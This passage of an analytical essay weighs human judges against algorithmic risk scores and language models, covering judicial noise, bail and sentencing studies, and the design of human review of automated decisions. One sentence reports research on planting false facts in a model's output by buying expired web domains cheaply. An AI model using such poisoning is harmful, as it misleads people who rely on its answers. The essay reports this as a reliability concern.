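However, a defendant's sentence can depend on which judge he gets. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein discuss a study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Some judges were harsher overall, and judges also differed in which offenders they treated most harshly.

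The book uses a standard formula to combine noise of this kind with bias, which is the average error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and the right sentence is 2. Their average is 4 years, so their bias is 2. The average squared error is the bias squared, which is 4, plus the variance of their sentences (noise squared), which is 2, for a total of 6. If all five gave him 4 years, the error would fall to 4. Reducing noise therefore lowers the error even if nobody knows the right sentence, provided the average doesn't change.

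This assumes that there is a right sentence, and that exceeding it is as bad as falling short by the same amount. Solove and Matsumi also see some value in inconsistency, because it can reflect real disagreement in society and because prejudice may do less harm if it varies between officials than if software applies it to everybody. The point about prejudice is a good reason to worry about a biased model that everyone uses, but it doesn't help the burglar who got six years because of which judge was on duty.

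Individual attention doesn't require this much variation. If one judge notices that the burglar acted under threat, another judge reading the same file should notice it too. Averaging several independent judgements also reduces noise without any software, and with four judges it would halve the typical deviation from the average. A court can average models too, and it can treat disagreement between good models as a warning that it needs more facts about those 160 defendants. Handing their cases to a single judge would make the outcome depend on which judge they got instead of which model the court used.

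### Software that reads the whole file

Language models can process witness statements, medical reports and a letter from the defendant's mother, which weakens the argument that only a person can consider circumstances that no form covers.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to act more like the judges but failed, and they called it a formalist judge.

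A *Washington Post* column, featured in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Which one it shows probably depends on the type of decision. Sympathy shouldn't determine whether a lower court applied the law correctly, but Woodson's sentence should have depended partly on his circumstances. In the original experiment, the judges' written reasons also didn't mention the defendant's personal characteristics. A human judge who is answerable for a decision can still give reasons that leave out what influenced him.

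The study used a single case and an older model, so it can't show how well current systems would judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 paper in *Justice Quarterly*, compared the sentences that several models proposed with the average sentence given by human judges. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but suggests that properly prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

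A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are and still be further from the right sentence. The five judges in the burglary example deviate from their average of 4 years by 1.2 years on average, so a model that proposes 5 years is closer to it than they typically are. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by only 2 on average. Testing against the average also counts it as an error when a judge departs from it because she noticed something her colleagues missed.

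Language models can be inconsistent too. When the legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times, its answers varied with the wording. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* described research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's output by buying expired web domains for as little as 60 dollars. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the claim that these models can make legal interpretation more objective by supplying evidence of what words mean. A judge who consults a model still exercises discretion in wording the question, because the wording can change the answer.

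Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support judges without trying to replace them. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine one such arrangement, in which a model helps to draft the judgment while the judge keeps control and takes responsibility. This would meet the demand for someone who can be held accountable, as long as the judge really makes the decision.

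University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin." If a case is so evenly balanced that a coin could decide it, a human has no advantage in accuracy, so a preference for a human judge must rest on something else, such as who has the standing to judge.

### Where a person must decide

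Only two of these arguments support having a human decide, and both are strongest in criminal courts. According to the argument from desert, a person should assess blame, at least until someone can show that software does this well. The argument about the dock would still apply even if software became excellent at assessing blame. Together they make a good case for human judges and juries in conviction and sentencing, but not for having judges predict reoffending without statistical help.

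The arguments about missing facts and being heard support a hearing or an appeal. The person who hears the case needs the power to change the result, but doesn't have to make every initial decision. A bank can approve loans automatically and still let a refused applicant explain an old default. Holding somebody responsible for the outcome doesn't require a human decider either. The head of an agency can be responsible for its software, as long as applicants can find out who she is and challenge the software's decisions.

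A better model is the right remedy when the existing one is too simple, uses unsuitable data or gives results that depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good models. Treating someone as an individual, in Jorgensen's sense, mainly means limiting which facts a decision may use. An institution can often do this more reliably by removing a fact from a formula than by asking an official to ignore it.

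## What people do when they see a score

A judge who sees a risk score at sentencing can err by following it when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias, or by overriding it when it is right.

It is tempting to look for both failures in the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person does what the tool recommends. But suppose a tool recommends the right decision in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases:

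| Reviewer | Agrees with the tool | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides well | 900 | 80 | 20 | 860 |
| Overrides at random | 900 | 20 | 80 | 740 |

The last two reviewers agree with the tool equally often, but one improves on its recommendations and the other makes them worse. Random overrides do harm because most of the recommendations they reverse were right. If both kinds of error count equally, a reviewer helps only when more than half of her overrides are correct. The first reviewer, who always agreed with the tool, may have signed everything unread, or she may have studied every file and missed the errors.

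People can also agree with a tool that has not influenced them. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, when judges were not shown a tool's recommendation, their decisions still matched it in 70% of cases. To find out how a score affects decisions, researchers therefore need to compare similar cases in which people saw different scores or no score.

### Do scores change decisions?

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The aim for nonviolent offenders was to keep a large share of those at low risk out of jail and prison, so the tool recommended diverting those who scored below a cut-off to some other punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just either side of the cut-off, as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin's pupils. Those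 just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

This comparison shows what happened near the cut-off. To estimate the effect of the whole policy, the researchers took the change in sentences among offenders whom the policy covered and subtracted the change among those it didn't cover. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges to pick out dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. (The method assumes that sentences for the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.)

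The result was disappointing partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The policy raised young people's chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 15 points. These judges may have predicted well but thought young people deserved less blame. In a study that measures only crime, such an override looks like a mistake. The scores were also weak predictors of reoffending. Even the researchers' own new model accounted for less than 3% of the variation.

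Virginia's rules allowed a sex offender's score only to lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score gave judges political cover for the leniency they already favoured.

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed the kind of bail they set but released only slightly more people. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and offences before trial increased along with releases.

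Kentucky's judges received recommendations as well as predictions, and the two can have separate effects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges got recommendations with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Bail decisions changed even where the predictions had not, as McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025). Albright thinks that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, for example, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him. An agency is therefore making policy when it words a recommendation, even if it regards the wording as a minor part of the software.

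The 2026 admissions experiment mentioned earlier tested a narrower question, whether it matters to an applicant which of two equally good models the university uses. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications from its 2022 admissions round. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit someone, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

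When the two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to the choice of model, and say the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But for an applicant with a 4% chance of admission, one point is a quarter of that chance, so an effect too small for the experiment to detect might still matter a great deal to them.

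The result also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them sensibly. They may have given the scores some weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as nearly the same. The university had told them to use scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention and set no cut-offs. Staff who must justify themselves every time they depart from a score might behave differently.

### Do people decide better with a score?

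The Dane County trial provides the best evidence from a court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. In a random half of cases, she saw the scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

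They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The selective labels problem hides the first kind of error, but because chance decided which cases came with a score, the researchers could still compare the two halves. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well on a signature bond. These are invented figures:

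| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well | *N* − 600 | *N* − 620 |
| Total errors | *N* − 450 | *N* − 490 |

In this example, the judge makes 40 fewer errors with the score, whatever *N* is. In the real trial, the score did not significantly change her error rate.

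Seeing the tool's recommendation changed some of the judges' decisions. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it 52% of the time if they had seen the recommendation and 43% if they hadn't. When it recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail 11% of the time if they had seen the recommendation and 15% if they hadn't. Agreement with the tool rose from 70% to about 76%, while cash bail remained at roughly a quarter of all decisions. Seeing the recommendations changed which people got cash bail in some cases, but it didn't make the decisions more accurate.

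The tool alone did worse than the unaided judge. It also did worse than the judge who saw its advice, although the researchers could only calculate a range for that gap because no defendant had his bail set by the score alone. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate. They used interim data, and in the earlier version the researchers ask readers to treat the results as an illustration of the method, so the final analysis could differ. The trial also covers only one county, and cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some defendants pay.

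A study of bail in another American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, seems to point the other way. It examined how judges' overrides turned out, using the random assignment of cases to deal with selective labels. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

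Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the researchers tried to find out what the better judges were doing. They collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. The better judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups responded to facts the algorithm had missed, but only the better judges picked useful ones. Meehl wanted this kind of count. The study covers only 62 judges, so the better group has about six people, too few to draw firm conclusions about what makes a judge good at overriding.

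The two bail studies are less contradictory than they look. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. Most defendants there behaved well, so a tool that recommends cash bail more often will tend to recommend it unnecessarily more often, and the analysis counted each unnecessary recommendation as one error. Someone who thinks a missed offence is much worse than unnecessary cash bail would judge the tool more favourably. Whether overrides help also depends on the quality of the tool, because a judge needs more insight to improve on a good tool than on a poor one.

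In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together, on tasks from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense if people can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, because the answers they change will then tend to be only as accurate as their own judgment.

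These averages come from experiments that gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no information about which answers had been correct. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

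Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Berger and colleagues measured how far the combination was above or below the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different tasks:

| | Average result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 0.31 below | 0.48 below to 0.11 below |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 above | 0.18 below to 0.48 above |

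An explanation may persuade people to trust an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. With feedback, they can learn which explanations tend to go with good answers. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something other than feedback may explain the finding. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero. The finding is a good reason to run a randomized experiment, but a weaker reason to expect better decisions in courts, where judges get little feedback.

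### Do reviewers catch mistakes and bias?

Laboratory experiments give little support for the usual assumption behind laws requiring human oversight, that the person will notice when the machine has gone wrong. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would misbehave before trial. Those who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score itself. They were poor at judging the score's accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also pushed their predictions of risk up for black defendants and down for white ones.

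Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 members of the public, examined decisions as well as predictions. Some participants decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score made the loan group less willing to lend at any given level of risk, which reduced lending by about 8%. A government might want such a loan scheme to take some risks to help poorer homeowners. A score can therefore improve staff's estimates of risk but also lead them to give risk more weight than the policy intended. The participants weren't officials and no real loans were at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a government office.

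Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested oversight more directly in 2024, in an online experiment with 292 people. Participants chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another person. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, but they were less likely to intervene when the predictions were at their worst. The option to adjust made the final results less accurate. Human oversight may therefore make people more comfortable with a system without making it safer.

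These participants had no experience of the decisions they were making, but professionals may not do much better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system, and followed the discriminatory advice just as readily as the fair advice. Those who had the fair system showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The decisions were simulated, so the experiment can't show how they would treat real applicants, but it suggests that correcting the software would help more than relying on professionals to notice its bias.

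The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. For a time, the Allegheny tool described earlier showed call screeners some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screeners were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Another study of the county, which Lee and colleagues also summarise, found that black children were more likely than white children to be referred for investigation. The gap was 9% with the screeners' decisions and would have been 20% with the algorithm alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since the study would also need to show which children were in danger.

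The screeners probably did better than the people in the experiments because they knew more about each case. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records, so they had information that could contradict a wrong score. A participant with only a short description and a score has little to check the score against.

A reviewer with extra information can still be unfair. In an earlier paper, Albright found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and set harsher terms for black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Virginia, black defendants also got harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had widened racial gaps statewide, but the gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Judges' discretion may therefore add to a tool's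 bias instead of canceling it out.

### When the score is no longer new

Judges may treat their first risk score differently from their thousandth. They may come to trust a tool so much that they stop checking it, or see so many warnings that they ignore them all, or gradually learn when the tool is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

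They divide the effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes when someone first uses it. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it all along. Suppose a tool helps new users make five more correct decisions per 100, but only two more after they have used it for a year. The habituation effect is then minus three. A week-long trial would measure a gain of five, which would not last.

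Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the way using the tool changes the decisions people later make without it. This matters for the Dane County trial because the same judge handled cases with and without a score. If she learned from the scores which facts to look for, her unaided decisions would have improved, and the trial would understate the tool's benefit. If she came to depend on the scores, her unaided decisions would have worsened, and the trial would overstate the benefit. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that earlier cases were influencing later ones and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may not have been sensitive enough.

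One proposed remedy is to randomise judges instead of cases. Some judges would always see scores, some never would, and the rest would start or stop at staggered dates. Comparing judges who have just started seeing scores with those who have always had them would show whether judges get used to the scores. Judges who have just stopped would show any loss of skill. A state could run such a trial, but a county with only a few judges couldn't.

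The longest records come from Virginia and Kentucky, where judges used the scores less as time passed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that courts have so far shown no sign of over-reliance, although they want longer studies. This eases the fear that judges will simply defer to the scores, but it also suggests that they may neglect a good tool. Judges in Virginia may have used theirs less because it gave them little useful information, or because they never learned which of its scores to trust. Berger and colleagues could track people's progress from case to case in only three of the 74 studies. In those three, people learned to follow the AI when it was more accurate than they were, provided they had information to learn from.

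People in other settings may still rely too heavily on scores. Sentencing judges hear arguments from both sides, have time to think, and are used to trusting their own judgement. A junior bank employee with a queue of files and a daily target has far less reason to question a score.

### Safeguards that the evidence supports

The strongest case is for testing the person and the tool together before relying on either to correct the other. An institution can do this by withholding the score in a random share of cases and comparing the results with those from cases where the person saw it. Testing only the tool's accuracy isn't enough, because an accurate score may not improve the decisions of someone who uses it badly.

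Institutions should also record what happens after each person's overrides, because the average doesn't show how much people's results differ. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, taking away every judge's power to override would have stopped many bad decisions, but also the good ones made by the best 10% of judges. A record of past overrides could identify those judges, but with 62 judges a few may look good by luck, so the court would have to check that they also did well in later cases.

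The record needs to include the reason for the override. A judge who thinks the score overestimates a young man's risk is making a prediction, which the court can check if she releases him. If she accepts the score but thinks he deserves a lighter sentence because he is young, his later behaviour won't show whether she was right. Counting both kinds of override as failed predictions whenever he reoffends would push judges towards considering only risk.

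Feedback is promising but unproven, and the evidence doesn't support adding explanations without it. Public pressure seems to do little good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the judges' increased agreement with the algorithm was a poor measure of whether their decisions had improved.

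## What a human review needs in order to work

Many governments allow the use of an algorithm if a person oversees it, but few ask for evidence that the person can do this. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

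Green, who with Yiling Chen ran the experiments described above, thinks most research shows that people can't provide the protection these policies are meant to provide, though he notes that the Allegheny screeners are an exception. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

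Green also argues that a promise of oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations. Green finds a similar contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The court allowed the score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it, but there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

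Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their chief had chosen to give them the system.

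### Testing the oversight first

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how far the agency can trust it and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping if tests show a benefit | Only people |
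| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping if tests show a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show by experiment that this improves decisions. It would test members of the public in a laboratory, then professionals, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

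This burden could keep a worse human practice in place. Suppose an agency's officials wrongly refuse 120 of every 1,000 applicants, and would wrongly refuse only 90 with a new tool. If the agency decides 10,000 cases a year and approval takes two years, the delay causes 600 additional wrongful refusals. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform in other ways. But the agency may not make those reforms.

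Still, nobody would know about the 30 avoidable refusals per 1,000 without a test, so the objection supports testing quickly more than skipping the test. A randomised trial would show how well both the old and new methods worked. Green's laboratory stage could also lead an agency to abandon a useful tool because members of the public did badly with it. They would lack the knowledge of each case that probably helped the Allegheny screeners.

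### What the reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an analysis in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. If all four are necessary, strength in one can't make up for the lack of another, so a well-trained reviewer who can't change the outcome is ineffective.

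A reviewer needs information beyond the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives examples. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can catch such mistakes if she can see other records or telephone the person. The draft also warns that more information can introduce more prejudice, and that people may find further enquiries unpleasant.

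A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the tool's typical mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to have gotten wrong. This seems sensible, but Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Whether reviewers have enough time is easier to check, because a regulator could work it out from the staff rota. A reviewer who gets 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, with no breaks. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can do 24 a day, and the agency needs ten reviewers. If it employs only one, either 216 files a day go unread or she is rushing through them without a proper review.

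The reviewer also needs authority to change the outcome, and a practical way to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a person's authority, skill and willingness to intervene from the effort, cost and time that intervening takes. A clerk may be entitled to reverse a refusal but have to fill in three forms and find a supervisor first. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class.

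Disagreeing with a prediction shouldn't put a reviewer at a disadvantage either. In one of the Dutch examples, an insurance intermediary tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A daily target can also discourage disagreement, even without such an instruction. If the reviewer with 240 files spends 20 minutes on one, she loses the time she had for nine others.

Finally, the reviewer should record her reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this whether she agrees or disagrees with the algorithm, because agreeing is less work if only overrides require an explanation. But having to write down reasons can also favour the algorithm's output. The Dutch authority imagines an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership, then doubts herself because an algorithm gave his cover letter a 9. Even if her impression is better founded,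 it is harder to write down than a score.

### Which files a person sees

Oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out. Suppose that the 240 daily files include 60 refusals, that 48 files are close to the cut-off, and that six people a day appeal. At 20 minutes a file, the main designs compare as follows:

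| Design | Files a day | Reviewers needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 240 | 10 | Errors that reviewers accept because they trust the score |
| Review refusals only | 60 | 2.5 | People wrongly approved |
| Review uncertain cases | 48 | 2 | Mistakes the software makes confidently |
| Review on appeal | 6 | 0.25 | People who never appeal |
| Judge every case before seeing the score | 240 | 10 or more | Mistakes the person and the software share |

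Reviewing every case also gives people the most chances to overturn correct decisions. Reviewing only refusals makes sense when a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval, but it doesn't protect a borrower whom the software has approved for a loan she can't repay.

Reviewing uncertain cases is economical, but the institution has to define "uncertain" carefully. A common measure is entropy,

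*H* = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the predicted risk. It is highest, at 1, when the risk is 50%. For the bank that refuses anyone above a 5% risk, an applicant exactly at the cut-off has an entropy of only 0.29. An applicant with a 50% risk has the maximum, although the bank would refuse him without hesitation. If the bank sent its high-entropy files for review, it would mostly be sending the wrong ones. Entropy also doesn't show whether the estimate came from 1,000 similar borrowers or five.

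Even a good measure of uncertainty can't detect a wrong fact in the record, and a wrong fact may produce a very confident score. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in American food-stamp payments, with people reviewing the files that software flagged. When the software flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the simulation's target, compared with 25 when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged files. Better flagging wouldn't have revealed the kinds of error the software couldn't detect, so some files need a review even when nothing looks wrong.

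Human review can make decisions less accurate if the reviewers get too many of the hard cases wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated review for an environmental prediction task. Without review, 92.7% of decisions were correct. Passing uncertain cases to reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised this to 93.6%, but with reviewers who were right 90% of the time it fell to 91.3%. The exact figures won't carry over to loans or bail, but institutions making those decisions also need to know how accurate their reviewers are.

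Some systems withhold uncertain predictions, so that the person must decide alone. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) warn that this creates two tracks, one with predictions and one without. Groups with little data get more uncertain predictions, so their members may wait longer and depend more on which official they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer, on legal grounds, to show uncertain predictions with a warning, but say it is unclear whether this improves decisions. (They cite Angelova and colleagues' findings as evidence about lenders' overrides, but that study was of bail judges.) In a medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI but changed the kind of errors people made, increasing false negatives.

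Review on appeal takes little work because reviewers examine only the decisions that people challenge. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and who may not know they can appeal. Even if they win, the flat or university place they applied for may be gone.

Asking the reviewer for a judgement before showing her the score is more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. It takes at least as long as reviewing every case, and the reviewer may still change her mind to match the score. But the institution has a record of her first judgement, so it can find out whether she improved it by changing her mind.

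An institution can also combine designs. In the example, it could review 24 borderline refusals, the six appeals and 12 files picked at random from the rest. That comes to 42 files, or 14 hours' work, which two people could manage.

### Checking the reviewers

Like the agreement rate, the share of decisions that reviewers overturn doesn't show whether their reviews are good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. It is better to take a random sample of reviewed files, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software, and have other people decide them again without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision.

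Suppose reviewers have gone through 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and reversed 400:

| | Reviewer reversed the decision | Reviewer left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 10,000 × 4% = 400 | 9,600 |
| Files decided again | 200 | 400 |
| Second decision differs from the reviewer's | 80 | 20 |
| Estimated errors among all the files | 160 introduced | 480 missed |

The other 240 reversals corrected an error. The software therefore made about 720 errors. The reviewers caught a third of them but added 160 of their own, so the total fell only to 640. An institution that looked only at reversals would not learn about the 480 errors the reviewers missed. The 480 is a rough estimate, because a sample of this size is consistent with anything from about 300 to 730, and the second group of people can be wrong too.

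An institution can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing reviewers with planted cases, for which it already knows the right answer. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the Dutch authority suggested testing assessors with deliberately misleading cases. These tests show only whether a reviewer notices the kinds of mistake the institution chose to plant.

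Green wants agencies to track overrides by race. A difference in overturn rates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are biased. If reviewers reverse 10% of refusals in one group and 5% in another, they may be favouring the first group, or the software's refusals may have been wrong twice as often for that group. To tell which, the institution has to estimate how many errors reviewers corrected, introduced and missed in each group.

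Appeals need a similar check. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* says that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences, and recommends checking that a different person re-examines each case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 30 rightly win. The agency then re-examines 200 of the 900 who didn't appeal and finds that 18 were wrongly refused. That suggests about 81 wrongful refusals among the 900, so the appeals corrected only about a quarter of all wrongful refusals.

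### Explanations people can use

A refused applicant can't challenge a decision if she doesn't know what to dispute. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority thinks an explanation should let people check their data and contest the result. One popular kind is the counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved if your debt were 2,000 lower". Software usually finds it by looking for the smallest change to the applicant's facts that would change the decision:

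minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve.

Here *x* is her recorded facts, *x*′ is a changed version of them, *d* measures how different the two are, and *f* is the model's decision.

Suppose approval requires 600 points and an applicant has 580. She gains a point for every 100 less in debt or 250 more in income. She would have been approved with 2,000 less debt, with 5,000 more income, or with 1,000 less debt and 2,500 more income. All three explanations are true, and which one she hears depends on how the lender defines the smallest change. In the user study *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants judged such advice by what was feasible for them, so no single definition will suit everybody.

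This advice may help her get the next loan, but it assumes that the refusal was correct. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that someone who wants to challenge a decision needs different information. She needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, but she doesn't need to prove that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a loan applicant's file shows debts of 9,000, but she owes only 6,000. If the lender tells her she would have been approved with debts of 7,000, she will see the mistake at once. If it tells her she needed 5,000 more in income, she may never find out. Both statements describe the model accurately, and a lender that wants to avoid complaints can choose the second.

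Discrimination is even harder to uncover this way. Huang and Grote think that a man who would have got a job if he were white should be able to contest the decision, even if an extra year's experience would also have got him the job. But advice about how to succeed next time leaves out facts that people can't change, such as race. A model may treat someone differently only because of a combination of characteristics, and there are seven combinations to test for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Many lenders don't record race, so testing whether it changes the model's output would reveal nothing, even if postcode were acting as a proxy for it.

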